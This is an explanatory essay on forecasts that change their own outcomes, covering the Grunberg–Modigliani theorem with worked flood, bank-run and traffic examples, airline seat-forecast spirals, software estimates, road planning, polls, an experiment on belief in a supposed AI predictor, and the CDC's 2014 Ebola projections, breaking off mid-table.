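The proof uses L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability a drawing is enough. On a square graph, the forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The forecast and the result are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is self-consistent wherever the curve for R meets this diagonal. The curve starts on the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it can't be above it. A curve with no breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

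A probability lies between 0 and 1, but other quantities may have no limits. If workers always demanded wage rises that pushed inflation one point above the published forecast, R(F) would be F + 1. The curve would run parallel to the diagonal, so no inflation forecast could be right. In practice, something would stop inflation from rising for ever, and the curve would have to bend and cross the diagonal.

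Simon considered two ways polls might affect voters. Some may back the side that is ahead (a bandwagon effect), and others the side that is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if the last poll showed a tie, but loses half a point for every point above 50% that the poll gives her. If a pollster publishes 60%, she will win 55%, but if he publishes 56.7%, she will win 56.7%.

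Grunberg and Modigliani also extended their theorem to forecasts of several variables. They concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events arise in making an accurate private prediction. If an economist could do that, publishing her forecast shouldn't stop her from being right.

### A harm that people can prevent

A public forecast of a preventable harm works in the same way. Suppose a town has a 0.8 chance of a serious flood if everybody ignores the danger. People take more precautions the higher the published forecast is, and the chance of a flood becomes

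R(F) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9F)

A forecast of 0 leaves the chance at 0.8, and a forecast of 1 would bring it down to 0.08. To find the self-consistent forecast, set F equal to R(F):

F = 0.8 − 0.72F, so F = 0.8 / 1.72, or about 0.465

If the forecaster publishes 0.465, people do enough to bring the chance of a flood down from 0.8 to 0.465.

She could also reach this figure by correcting her forecast repeatedly. She starts with 0.8 and works out that publishing it would reduce the chance to 0.224. If she published 0.224 instead, people would do less and the chance would be 0.639. Publishing 0.639 would make it 0.340. The forecasts are alternately too high and too low, but each error is 72% of the size of the one before, so the forecasts approach 0.465. After ten corrections, she is within about 0.013 of it.

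In this case, every correction provokes a new reaction, as Morgenstern thought, but each reaction requires a smaller correction than the last, and the regress leads to an accurate forecast.

### When the corrections never settle

The corrections don't always shrink. Suppose instead that each household in the town takes precautions once the forecast passes its own threshold, and that these thresholds are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6. The chance of a flood then stays at 0.8 for any forecast up to 0.3, falls in a straight line to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.6, and stays at 0.1 for higher forecasts. A forecast of 0.45 is self-consistent because it leads to a 0.45 chance of a flood.

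Repeated correction will not lead the forecaster to a forecast that stays accurate once published. If she starts with 0.8, everybody takes precautions and the chance falls to 0.1. If she then corrects the forecast to 0.1, nobody takes precautions and the chance returns to 0.8. Even if she starts at 0.46, close to the answer of about 0.45, the corrections run 0.427, 0.504, 0.323, 0.746, 0.1 and 0.8, and then alternate between 0.1 and 0.8 forever. Around 0.45 the response is so steep that each error is more than twice as large as the one before.

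Roger Buck accepted the 1954 theorem but misunderstood it. He thought a correct public forecast depended on the corrected forecasts converging on some value, so that the forecaster eventually caught up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake. Their theorem requires R to be bounded and continuous. Both flood examples meet that condition, so a self-consistent forecast exists in each, even though the corrections converge in only one.

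A forecaster who knows R can solve the equation instead of going through the corrections. If it is too complicated to solve directly, she can search for the answer. A forecast of 0.25 is too low, because it would lead to a probability of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.5 is too high, because it would lead to 0.333. The answer lies between them, so she can try the midpoint, keep whichever half contains the answer, and repeat this until she is as close as she likes to 0.45.

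This is also the best reply to Morgenstern. People react only to the forecast that the economist publishes, whereas his chain of reactions and counter-reactions would require them to react to every draft. She can therefore make all her corrections before publishing. But if she doesn't know R and has to learn about it by publishing forecasts and seeing what happens, it matters a great deal whether her corrections converge.

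### Responses that jump

The theorem fails if R can jump. Suppose the town has a single flood barrier, and the mayor closes it only if the forecast is above 0.5. The chance of a flood is 0.8 with the barrier open and 0.1 with it closed. No forecast is correct, because any forecast up to 0.5 is too low and any higher one is too high. The forecaster's smallest possible error is 0.3, which she gets by publishing exactly 0.5. On the drawing, the curve drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. She could still correctly state the chance of a flood with the barrier open and the chance with it closed.

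Each household in the previous example also had a sharp threshold for acting, but the thresholds differed, so the overall response was smooth. Continuity is therefore a more reasonable assumption when many people each contribute a small part of the response than when one official determines all of it.

Critics have found jumps in less obvious places, and Harel reviews several of these objections. Karl Egil Aubert pointed out in 1982 that vote shares are not continuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can win 50% or 60% but not 54%. Suppose nine of the voters have decided, five of them for her, and the tenth votes for her only if the forecast gives her half the votes or less. Then a forecast of 50% leads to 60%, a forecast of 60% leads to 50%, and any other forecast is wrong because those are the only two possible results.

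In the same year, Audun Øfsti and Dag Østerberg made the related objection that newspapers and voters round their figures, so a forecast of 42.8752% has the same effect as one of 43%. In the first flood example, rounding leaves the forecaster without an exactly correct figure. If she can publish only whole percentages, a forecast of 46% leads to a chance of 46.9%, which rounds to 47%, and a forecast of 47% leads to a chance of 46.2%, which rounds to 46%.

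These objections defeat the claim that an exactly correct forecast must exist, but they may not matter much in practice. The rounded flood forecasts are wrong by less than one point, an error too small to detect in any record of floods. In an election with ten million voters, one contrary voter can make the forecast wrong by only one vote. The practical importance of the objections depends on how far the outcome moves at each jump. It moves a long way when the mayor closes the barrier, and it would in an election if a million voters all switched sides when a poll passed 50%.

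Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that large jumps are common. Shops charge $39.99 instead of $40 because they believe many customers would refuse to pay $40, and if they are right, demand drops suddenly at that price. He suggested that the 1954 theorem might be logically flawless but apply to nothing. That goes too far, since a jump rules out a correct forecast only if it makes the curve miss the diagonal. If the self-consistent price forecast is $25, a jump in customers' reactions at $40 does not affect it. Harel concludes more carefully that when R is not continuous, a correct forecast may or may not exist, and one has to examine each case.

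Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further problem in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. One possible reason is that the forecast reveals the data behind it. Suppose early and late harvests are equally likely, and an economist knows which is coming. If traders also knew, they would adjust their purchases and wheat would sell at $5 either way. If they didn't, it would sell at $4 after an early harvest and $6 after a late one.

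If she publishes a different price in each case, traders can tell which harvest is coming, so wheat sells at $5 in both cases and at least one of her forecasts is wrong. If she publishes $5 in both cases, traders learn nothing and the price is $4 or $6. Traders' response changes abruptly because even a one-cent difference between the two forecasts would reveal the timing of the harvest. She can be right by forecasting an even chance of $4 or $6, but only if she ignores what she knows about the harvest.

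### What the forecaster has to know

Even if a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster needs to know R to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that anyone who can predict prices privately can also know R, because they must be able to work out how people form expectations and act on them, and so how people would react to a public forecast.

But a private forecast may require much less knowledge than that. An economist might predict the wheat price accurately for years because growers plant roughly the same area every spring. She would not learn from this how the growers would react if a newspaper warned of a glut.

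She also needs to know how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the self-consistent forecast differs with the degree of belief, so a forecaster may never discover it even when it exists. In the first flood example, she publishes 0.465 because she expects people to take her forecast at face value. If they respond only half as strongly as she expects, the chance of a flood will be about 0.63. She should have published 0.588, the self-consistent forecast for people who half believe her.

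*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecaster who advises a decision maker and wants to minimise her expected squared error. If she knows exactly how he will react to her forecast, she allows for his reaction in full and her forecasts are unbiased. If she is uncertain about his reaction, her best forecast is generally biased, meaning that it differs from the average outcome she expects. The size of the bias depends on how strong his reaction is on average and how much it varies.

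The flood example shows why. Each point added to the forecast lowers the chance of a flood by 0.72 points. If the effect could be either 0.22 or 1.22 points, with equal probability, the average would still be 0.72, but the forecaster would do better to publish about 0.43 than 0.465. The chance of a flood would then average 0.49, so her forecast would be too low on average. She accepts this bias because a lower forecast provokes a smaller response, which leaves her less uncertain about the result.

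### Learning from last year's error

A forecaster who doesn't know R may still learn from experience, and the public may too. Palacio-Vera reports that the economist K. W. Rothschild studied this in 1964 using a model of farm prices. Farmers plant according to the price they expect, but the crop reaches the market later, so prices tend to swing between high and low. Rothschild found that if the market met certain conditions for stability and the public forecast was perfect, the price would swing less and less until it settled. If the forecast was imperfect, the price never settled at its equilibrium, whether farmers believed the forecast fully or partly.

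Palacio-Vera himself reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that people revise their expectations after each mistake. His model has two main kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their savings when they expect a run.

In a simplified version with only hermits, drivers choose between two equally good roads, A and B. If they expect 70% of drivers to take road A, only 30% do. If they then correct the whole error and expect 30% the next day, 70% take road A, and the share alternates between 30% and 70% forever. But if they correct only three quarters of each error, they expect 40% on the second day, 55% on the third and 47.5% on the fourth, and the actual shares on those days are 60%, 45% and 52.5%. The swings shrink, and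 the traffic settles into an even split between the roads.

A forecaster who announces at the outset that the traffic will end up evenly split will therefore be right, even if many drivers don't believe her and she doesn't know how many do. Traffic also stabilizes when drivers are a mixture of hermits and trackers, and if there are equal numbers of each, their reactions cancel out and the forecast has no effect. In this model, hermits make public forecasting easier, whereas Morgenstern thought contrary reactions made it impossible.

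But her forecast is about where the traffic will settle, so it is little use to somebody who wants to know about tomorrow's journey. Palacio-Vera also points out that conditions may change before the system settles. If the council closes a lane on road A after a week, drivers have to start adjusting again. He acknowledges that his results depend on assumptions such as straight-line responses, no thresholds, and people who always adjust towards what happened last time. The mayor who closes the barrier only above one half violates the no-threshold assumption, and no amount of adjustment would produce a correct forecast for him.

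### Inventors and saboteurs

In all these cases, people's reactions are predictable, at least in principle, and nobody is trying to prove the forecaster wrong. Harel calls this weak self-defeating reactivity, and thinks it only sometimes makes a correct public forecast impossible. He distinguishes it from two other kinds that he thinks always do.

Harel calls a reaction strong if nobody could have predicted it, like the engineer's invention in his asteroid example. He argues that R is then undefined, because the physicist could not have predicted the invention from anything known beforehand. He admits that people can be creative without having heard a forecast, which can make private forecasts wrong too, but he thinks an alarming prediction can prompt inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

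This argument is convincing if the physicist has to say yes or no, but less so if she can give a probability, because she can estimate the chance that somebody will find a solution without knowing what it will be. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a public warning will lead to a successful device, she can announce a 90% chance of a collision. Her estimate of R may be poor, but R still exists, and poor estimates are a familiar problem that forecasters can work on.

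The third kind, which Harel calls vicious, occurs when people set out to make the forecast false. He describes it as a game in which the scientist announces a number and then somebody who controls the outcome chooses a different one. Grunberg and Modigliani had already compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first. They agreed that a correct public forecast was impossible in this case, but didn't think it mattered much in practice.

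In Harel's example, a ministry economist sets the price of wheat using his own forecasts of supply and demand. The growers want a higher price, so they deliberately grow less than he predicted. They lose money that year, but the shortage makes his price look too low, and the minister may raise it. Harel suggests that firms under price controls may do the same, and mentions that earlier price caps on food in Hungary led to shortages. He accepts that such cases would be hard to verify because the firms would hide what they were doing. A simpler explanation for the shortages is that firms produce less when a cap makes production less profitable.

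Saboteurs also need enough control over the outcome. Growers with a tenth of the country's wheat can make a forecast of the harvest wrong, but not by much more than a tenth. Harel's proof assumes that saboteurs can choose any outcome.

Morgenstern's example differs from this case because neither man is trying to falsify a forecast. Holmes wants to escape and Moriarty wants to catch him. A forecast that Holmes will ride to Dover still defeats itself, since Holmes will get off early if he knows that Moriarty has read it. But a forecast that each man is equally likely to choose either station can remain correct after publication if the two stations suit both men equally well, because neither man then has a reason to prefer one after reading it. In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which solves contests of this kind with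 probabilities and uses the same story.

### More than one correct forecast

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be several. R can cross the diagonal only once if it always falls as the forecast rises, as in the flood examples. It can cross more than once if it rises with the forecast, as it does for a bank whose depositors may panic.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year as long as the published forecast is no higher than 20%. Above 20%, depositors begin to withdraw, and the chance of failure rises in a straight line until it reaches 95% at a forecast of 60%, where it stays. Forecasts of 2%, about 34% and 95% would each match the chance of failure they produce, but small errors around the 34% forecast grow with each revision. If a forecaster publishes 35% and keeps revising her forecast to match the new chance of failure, she will go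 through 37%, 41%, 51% and 75% on her way to 95%. If she starts at 32%, she will end up at 2%.

A jump in the curve causes less trouble here than with the flood barrier. If all the depositors panicked as soon as the forecast passed 50%, the curve would jump up instead of down. The middle forecast would no longer be correct, but 2% and 95% still would be.

Palacio-Vera extends this to a group made up entirely of trackers. If they fully believe the forecaster, any published forecast comes true, because they all do what they expect the others to do. A correct private forecast is generally impossible, since nothing fixes the outcome until people form their expectations. This reverses Grunberg and Modigliani's view that the difficulties lie in private prediction and that publication adds little to them.

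In the same model, when people only partly believe a forecast, the forecaster's public prediction can be false even though she can privately predict the outcome exactly. For example, if she announces that 7/8 of the group will cooperate, but knows that the actual share will be half of whatever she announces, she can privately predict the correct share of 7/16.

When several forecasts are self-consistent, a forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone, though how her employer rewards her may affect her choice. If she says 95%, the bank will almost certainly fail and her forecast will look very accurate, but the bank's depositors would much prefer her to say 2%.

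## Plans that make their own forecasts come true

Many organisations can make their own forecasts come true without telling anybody, because they control something that the outcome depends on. In the bank example, by contrast, depositors had to hear the forecast. Suppose a bus company expects 100 people a day to use a route in the evening, so it runs one bus an hour. Few people are willing to wait that long in the dark, and about 100 a day travel. The forecast looks accurate when the company checks it against ticket sales, but 400 people a day might have travelled if a bus had run every ten minutes.

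The company used its forecast to set the timetable, and the timetable held down sales. The same thing can happen when an organisation uses a forecast to set a budget, a stock level or a deadline. Its records won't reveal the problem, because they show only what happened after the decision it made. But a self-fulfilling forecast doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If the fares from 300 extra passengers wouldn't have paid for the extra buses, the company was right to run one an hour.

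### Airline seats

Airlines sell seats on the same flight at different prices. If an airline sells too many cheap seats to people who book early, it will have none left for business travellers who book late and pay full fare. It therefore forecasts full-fare demand to decide how many seats to hold back.

The standard rule, which K. Littlewood published in 1972, is to hold back a seat if its chance of selling at the full fare, multiplied by that fare, is greater than the cheap fare. With fares of $400 and $100, the airline should hold back any seat that has more than a 25% chance of selling for $400. The rule assumes that full-fare demand is the same however many cheap seats are on sale.

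That assumption fails when people who would pay the full fare buy cheaper seats if they can. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives the example of a plane with 60 seats that attracts 50 passengers for every flight. All of them would pay $400, but they buy $100 seats while those last. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the airline holds back all 60 seats on the first flight, and on each later flight holds back as many as it sold at full fare on the previous one.

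| Flight | Seats held back | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | $17,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $14,000 |

After the first flight, the manager concludes that full-fare demand is 50, so she puts ten cheap seats on sale for the second. Ten passengers who would have paid $400 buy them. She sees only 40 full-fare sales, concludes that demand has fallen, and adds ten more cheap seats. By the sixth flight, everybody pays $100 and the revenue is $5,000.

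Eijken's own manager learns more slowly, because she applies Littlewood's rule to the whole history of full-fare sales instead of the latest figure. Her revenue also falls to $5,000, but only on the 257th flight. With one flight a day, that would take more than eight months, and she could easily mistake the decline for a change in the market.

In the simplified version, each forecast is ten seats too high until the forecast reaches zero. Zero is the only forecast that comes true, and it also brings in the least revenue.

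With 60 passengers instead of 50, any forecast from 0 to 60 would come true. An airline that held back 20 seats would sell the other 40 cheaply, and the last 20 passengers would have to pay full fare. Its forecast would be right every time, but it would earn $12,000 a flight instead of the $24,000 it could earn by holding back every seat. With 70 passengers, the same mistake would do no lasting harm if the airline counted the people it turned away as full-fare demand, because its forecast would rise after every flight until it held back every seat, which is the best policy.

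Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) worked out general conditions for the downward spiral in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. They modelled an airline that forecasts demand, sets its limits, observes its sales and forecasts again over a long series of flights. Under those conditions, if the airline ignores how cheap seats affect full-fare sales, those sales, the seats it holds back and its revenue all fall over time.

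In a conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) had already simulated a 100-seat flight on which the cheap fare was 70% of the full fare. About a third of the customers would buy only cheap tickets, a third would buy only full-fare tickets, and the rest would take whichever was cheaper. The best policy was to hold back 95 seats for full-fare customers. A manager who assumed that half the customers would buy only cheap tickets and half only full-fare tickets would have held back 70. That would have cost her some revenue, but updating her estimate from actual sales cost her much more. In ten simulated histories of up to 2,000 flights, the number of seats she held back spiralled down to its worst possible value. She would have done better to ignore the new data. Developers face the same problem when they retrain machine-learning models on outcomes those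 models have influenced.

*Research Highlights* (Belobaba, 2004), a presentation to an industry board at MIT, reports that real airlines had this problem in the early 2000s. They had kept business travellers from buying cheap tickets by attaching conditions, such as a Saturday-night stay, but competition from low-fare airlines led many to drop these conditions. In October 2001, American Airlines' cheapest return tickets between Boston and Seattle required a Saturday-night stay, and an unrestricted ticket cost $2,262. By May 2004, the cheapest tickets required only a one-day stay, and an unrestricted one cost $929. Forecasting systems designed for the old fares consistently underestimated full-fare demand, and many airlines were overriding them by hand.

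Revenue also fell for reasons other than the spiral. When Belobaba simulated a switch to simpler fares, revenue fell by 15%, from $64,716 to $55,221 a flight, even though the planes were slightly fuller. The top fare also fell, from $625 to $450. Spiralling forecasts may still have caused some of the 15% drop, since the simulated airlines based their forecasts on past bookings. An airline could separate the causes by withdrawing its cheap fares from a few randomly chosen flights and seeing how many passengers paid more.

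Shops can get into a similar spiral by running out of stock. Suppose customers want 80 loaves on half the days and 120 on the other half, and a baker makes 100 each day. She sells 80 or 100, an average of 90, so she starts making 90. Her average sales then fall to 85, and if she keeps cutting production to match her average sales, she will end up making 80. She can avoid this by treating her sales on days when she runs out as the minimum that customers wanted. This would not help Eijken's airline, because everyone who wants a seat gets one.

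*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows stock levels deteriorating like this in a simulation, but calls the result unrealistic because any stock manager would correct the forecast. The airlines' manual overrides support that view. But the error is harder to notice on a plane than in a bakery. A baker who runs out by noon can see customers still queuing, while a plane full of people on cheap tickets looks like a success. Passengers might also consider it a success, since the airline's loss in Eijken's example saves them money.

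### Software schedules

A manager who expects a software project to need a lot of work hires a large team, which can use up a large budget whether or not the job required it. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1985) studied this connection early on in *Impact of schedule estimation on software project behavior*, and later developed a detailed computer simulation of software projects. The simulation is based on interviews and observation at five organisations and has more than 100 causal links between factors such as hiring, training, errors and deadlines.

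*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) applied the simulation to a NASA project to write control software for a satellite. NASA had estimated that the work would take 1,100 person-days over 320 working days, but it took 2,200 person-days over 380 working days. Given NASA's original estimates, the simulation closely followed the project's actual course.

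Abdel-Hamid then asked which of two estimating methods would have been better for this project. An invented tool gave an estimate of 3,500 person-days, and COCOMO, a widely used formula, gave 1,305. Both gave a duration of 237 days. Abdel-Hamid simulated the project again with each estimate as the starting plan, instead of following the usual practice of comparing the estimates with the 2,200 person-days that NASA actually spent.

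| | Invented tool | COCOMO |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate (person-days) | 3,500 | 1,305 |
| Error against NASA's 2,200 | 59% | 41% |
| Simulated cost with this estimate | 3,516 | 2,588 |
| Error against that simulated cost | 0.5% | 50% |

COCOMO looks better on the usual test, but the invented tool's estimate is almost perfect in the simulation. Its high estimate led the simulated managers to assemble a large team at once, and the project took nearly as many person-days as they had expected. COCOMO's low estimate led them to start with too few people and hire more towards the end, so experienced staff had to stop work to train the newcomers. The invented tool's estimate was far more accurate, but the project took 928 more person-days with it than with COCOMO's.

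In a second experiment, he assumed that NASA had known the size of the program from the start, kept the schedule at 380 days, and varied the estimate of effort. The project took the least effort when the estimate was about 1,900 person-days, using 234 fewer person-days (10.6%) than NASA actually did. With a lower estimate, the project began with too few staff and had to hire later, which added work. With a higher one, people added features nobody needed or took longer breaks, in line with Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available. NASA's total of 2,200 person-days included the extra effort caused by last-minute hiring, so a manager who used that figure for an identical project would be budgeting for avoidable waste, and her team would probably use the whole budget.

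These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people behave. If people in the model slow down when they have time to spare, a generous estimate is bound to be wasteful. The model matched one NASA project well, but that doesn't show that programmers elsewhere slow down as much. Abdel-Hamid does cite some evidence from real work, a report by the software engineer Barry Boehm that team members doubled their effort as a major milestone approached.

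Magne Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg, two software researchers in Norway, published experiments in 2001 on how estimates affect programmers. Programmers who worked to an overoptimistic estimate spent less effort than those with a realistic one, but made more errors. A firm that looked only at hours would judge the low estimate accurate and not discover the errors until later.

A project can also match its estimate because the estimator understood the job, or because the team dropped features when the money ran out. To tell which happened, a firm would have to check what it received as well as what it paid. If the team delivers everything it promised with no more faults than usual, a tight estimate probably helped by reducing slack.

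### Roads built for predicted traffic

For much of the postwar period, British road planners forecast traffic and then tried to build enough roads to carry it. Critics called this "predict and provide". In 1989, the government forecast that traffic would grow by 83% to 142% by 2025 and announced a much larger road-building programme in response.

The planners' standard method of assessing a new road assumed that total traffic would be the same with or without it. But a faster road may lead people to make trips they wouldn't otherwise have made, drive instead of taking the train, or move further from work. In 1994 the government's advisers, the Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment, concluded that new roads can create extra traffic and probably do so quite extensively, though the amount varies widely from place to place. They also warned that even a little extra traffic could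 greatly change a scheme's value.

Suppose 40,000 drivers a day use a congested road, and planners expect widening it to save each of them 10 minutes, or about 6,700 hours a day in total. But the wider road attracts another 10,000 drivers, who slow everybody down until the saving is only 4 minutes. The original drivers save about 2,700 hours a day. The new drivers gain less than 4 minutes each, since the trip wasn't worth making before. If they gain 2 minutes on average, that adds about 300 hours. The total benefit is about 3,000 hours a day, less than half of what the planners expected.

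If the planners had forecast 50,000 drivers and widened the road for that reason, the traffic count would appear to confirm their forecast. But the count could have reached 50,000 for other reasons. Incomes may have risen, so more people could afford a car. Drivers may have switched from parallel roads, in which case the wider road filled up without adding to overall traffic. Planners also tend to build where they expect growth, and they may have been right to expect it there. The committee's conclusion is a reason to expect some extra traffic, but it can't be used to work out how much of the growth on any particular road came from building it.

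The government abandoned many of the 1989 schemes during the 1990s, and traffic has since grown by less than even the lower forecast. This may be because the forecast partly depended on building the roads it was used to justify, or because the forecasters overestimated growth in incomes and car ownership or did not foresee higher fuel taxes.

A road that fills up can still be worth building, because the new drivers also benefit from it. But once people have chosen homes and jobs that depend on the road, the forecast becomes hard to reverse. A low forecast can also become entrenched. If planners expect little traffic and build a narrow road, congestion keeps some drivers away, and the low traffic count makes the narrow road look sufficient.

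### Predictions of what a person will choose

People may also change their choices because they think somebody has predicted them. Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using four preregistered online experiments with 1,305 participants. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969.

In their main task, Box A always held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. No AI had actually made any predictions. The participants' choices could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

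In the first experiment, 41 of 100 participants in the AI group took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what was in it. In the second, which had 601 participants, 42% to 45% took only Box B with the supposed AI, compared with 15.3% with a random process. Somebody who takes only Box B gives up $1, out of a total of $4 if the box is full or $1 if it is empty.

Naito and Shirado suggest that people treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted. By that reasoning, somebody about to take only Box B should expect to find it full. But if the AI is right with probability p, taking only Box B earns 3p dollars on average and taking both earns 4 − 3p, so taking only Box B is better only if p is above two thirds. Participants in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who took one box gave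 similar estimates to those who took both, so belief in the AI's accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. People more willing to take risks were more likely to take only Box B, which suggests that some were gambling on the $3.

The third experiment described everyday situations, such as a job interview and an offer of mobile data, to 303 people. They chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction, so whatever caused the increase was not specific to AI.

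The fourth experiment tested whether such predictions could become more accurate over time. Its 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The prediction was always that one randomly chosen group would take only Box B and that the other would take both. Although the predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% during the experiment.

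The starting figure had to be near 50%. If 45% of each group took only Box B, the fixed prediction would be right for 45% of one group and 55% of the other. The increase came from the group whose prediction was always "both". By the last round, only 30.6% of that group still took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for 69.4%. Choices in the other group hardly changed.

Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. It fits the definition used here, but people could have adapted without believing in the AI. In the group where prediction accuracy rose, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone won nothing and saw that taking both would have paid $1. People could have learned from this to take both boxes. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy also stayed at about 57.6%, so they didn't become more convinced that it could predict them. To separate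 the two explanations, researchers could run the same five rounds with a box that a random process always left empty.

Even so, belief in the AI may have slowed people's learning. After four empty boxes, 30.6% still took only Box B, twice the share in the random condition of the second experiment. But people in that condition chose only once and had no losses to learn from, so the comparison is indirect. The stakes were also small, and the results may not carry over to choices about careers or medical treatment.

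Like the airline's forecast, the prediction affected the outcome by determining what was on offer. Participants in the group with the empty box did better by switching to both boxes but could never win more than $1 a round, while everyone in the other group won at least $3. An observer who compared only accuracy would prefer the prediction that left people with less money. Accurate medical predictions can be harmful for a similar reason if doctors use them to decide whom to treat.

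### Polls and betting odds

A pollster has no seats or money to allocate, so a poll can affect an election only through the people who hear about it. Simon showed that a poll could shift votes toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). But a poll leader's win is weak evidence of a bandwagon effect, because the people who support her in the polls usually vote for her anyway. Good news about her could also raise both her poll numbers and her vote.

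Experiments can rule out these explanations. In one, researchers told a diverse national sample about public support for three policies, or about the probability that the policies would pass, and varied the figures at random. The support figures changed people's views, but the probabilities had no effect. People became less favourable when they heard that few others supported a policy, but no more favourable when they heard that many did. An early poll that underestimates support for a policy could therefore do lasting damage, while one that overestimates it may have no effect. However, the experiment measured opinions about policies, and people may be harder to persuade when they vote for a party they have supported for years.

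Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had made the national result public, until a change in the law moved their voting earlier. In a 2015 paper, Rebecca Morton and three colleagues used this change to estimate how knowing the result affects voters. It reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points, and those who still voted were more likely to choose the winner. Because it comes from real votes, this is better evidence of a bandwagon effect than a survey can give. However, exit polls are nearly certain once most of the country has voted. An ordinary poll three weeks before an election leaves much more doubt, so its effect is probably smaller.

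Betting markets now publish election odds continuously. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that these odds matter mainly because donors, party officials and journalists use them to judge which candidates are still worth backing. He thinks the odds seldom affect most voters directly, and he accepts that the evidence on public forecasts is mixed and that people often overstate the forecasts' effects.

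Nechepurenko's clearest example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Before Biden's debate with Donald Trump on June 27, the betting site Polymarket put the chance that he would drop out at about 19%. It rose to 33% during the debate and to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew on July 21. The odds may have encouraged donors and party leaders to abandon him, but both groups had also watched the debate and could have reached the same conclusion without the odds. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused their panic.

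Nechepurenko also proposes a "signal credibility index" to predict which price movements will influence people. Movements score higher if they last, if most traders agree on them and if they don't come from a few large bets. Trump's price on Polymarket rose by about 11 cents after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it rose by about the same amount and stayed up. The index is about 0.15 for the first movement and 0.68 for the second. But Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the bets were, so he assumed a moderate level, and he judged part of the traders' agreement by eye. The index also doesn't measure influence itself. Testing it would require evidence that donors or officials responded more strongly to the second movement than they would have to the news alone.

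Nechepurenko reports research finding that the most visible platform for odds on the 2024 election was also the least accurate. If donors had relied on it, they could have stopped funding a candidate who still had a good chance of winning, and his defeat would then have made the odds look right.

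## Warnings that prevent what they predict

A preventive warning is a forecast that somebody issues in the hope that people will act on it and stop it coming true. Airlines and road planners, by contrast, don't usually mean to make their own forecasts come true, and the economist in Buck's wheat example didn't mean to make hers fail.

In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is angry. His announcement could have been a plain forecast or a warning, depending on its purpose, which also determines what counts as success. An economist who forecasts a wheat glut turns out to be wrong if growers respond by giving up wheat and the glut never comes, but a forecaster who warns a town about a flood gets what she wanted if the town strengthens its levee and stays dry.

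When a predicted harm does not occur, the warning may have caused the response that prevented it. But people may have responded for other reasons, such as seeing their neighbours fall ill, or the model may have overestimated the harm that would occur if nobody acted. The warning defeated itself only if it caused at least part of the response. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the evidence for each differs greatly between the three best-known cases.

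### Ebola in 2014

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model to project future cases. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015. They estimated that the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

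Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. Meltzer and colleagues also calculated that the epidemic would end if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or another setting where they were less likely to infect people. If the effort to reach that level began on September 23, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. A month's delay would raise the peak to 4,178. Meltzer's team expected the aid that governments had just promised to make the higher projections "very unlikely".

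Press reports concentrated on the largest number. In its headline for *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014), International Business Times reported that the CDC predicted 1.4 million cases by January, without mentioning the condition. Yet the article quoted the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, whose gut feeling was that current efforts would prevent this. In *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, Sheridan (2014) called the figure a worst case, although the CDC had produced it by extending the current trend and correcting for missed cases. The CDC described its estimates as "a warning and a call to action", according to Medical News Today.

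The CDC later checked its own projections. *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares them with the cases reported by December 27:

| | Projected cases | Reported cases |
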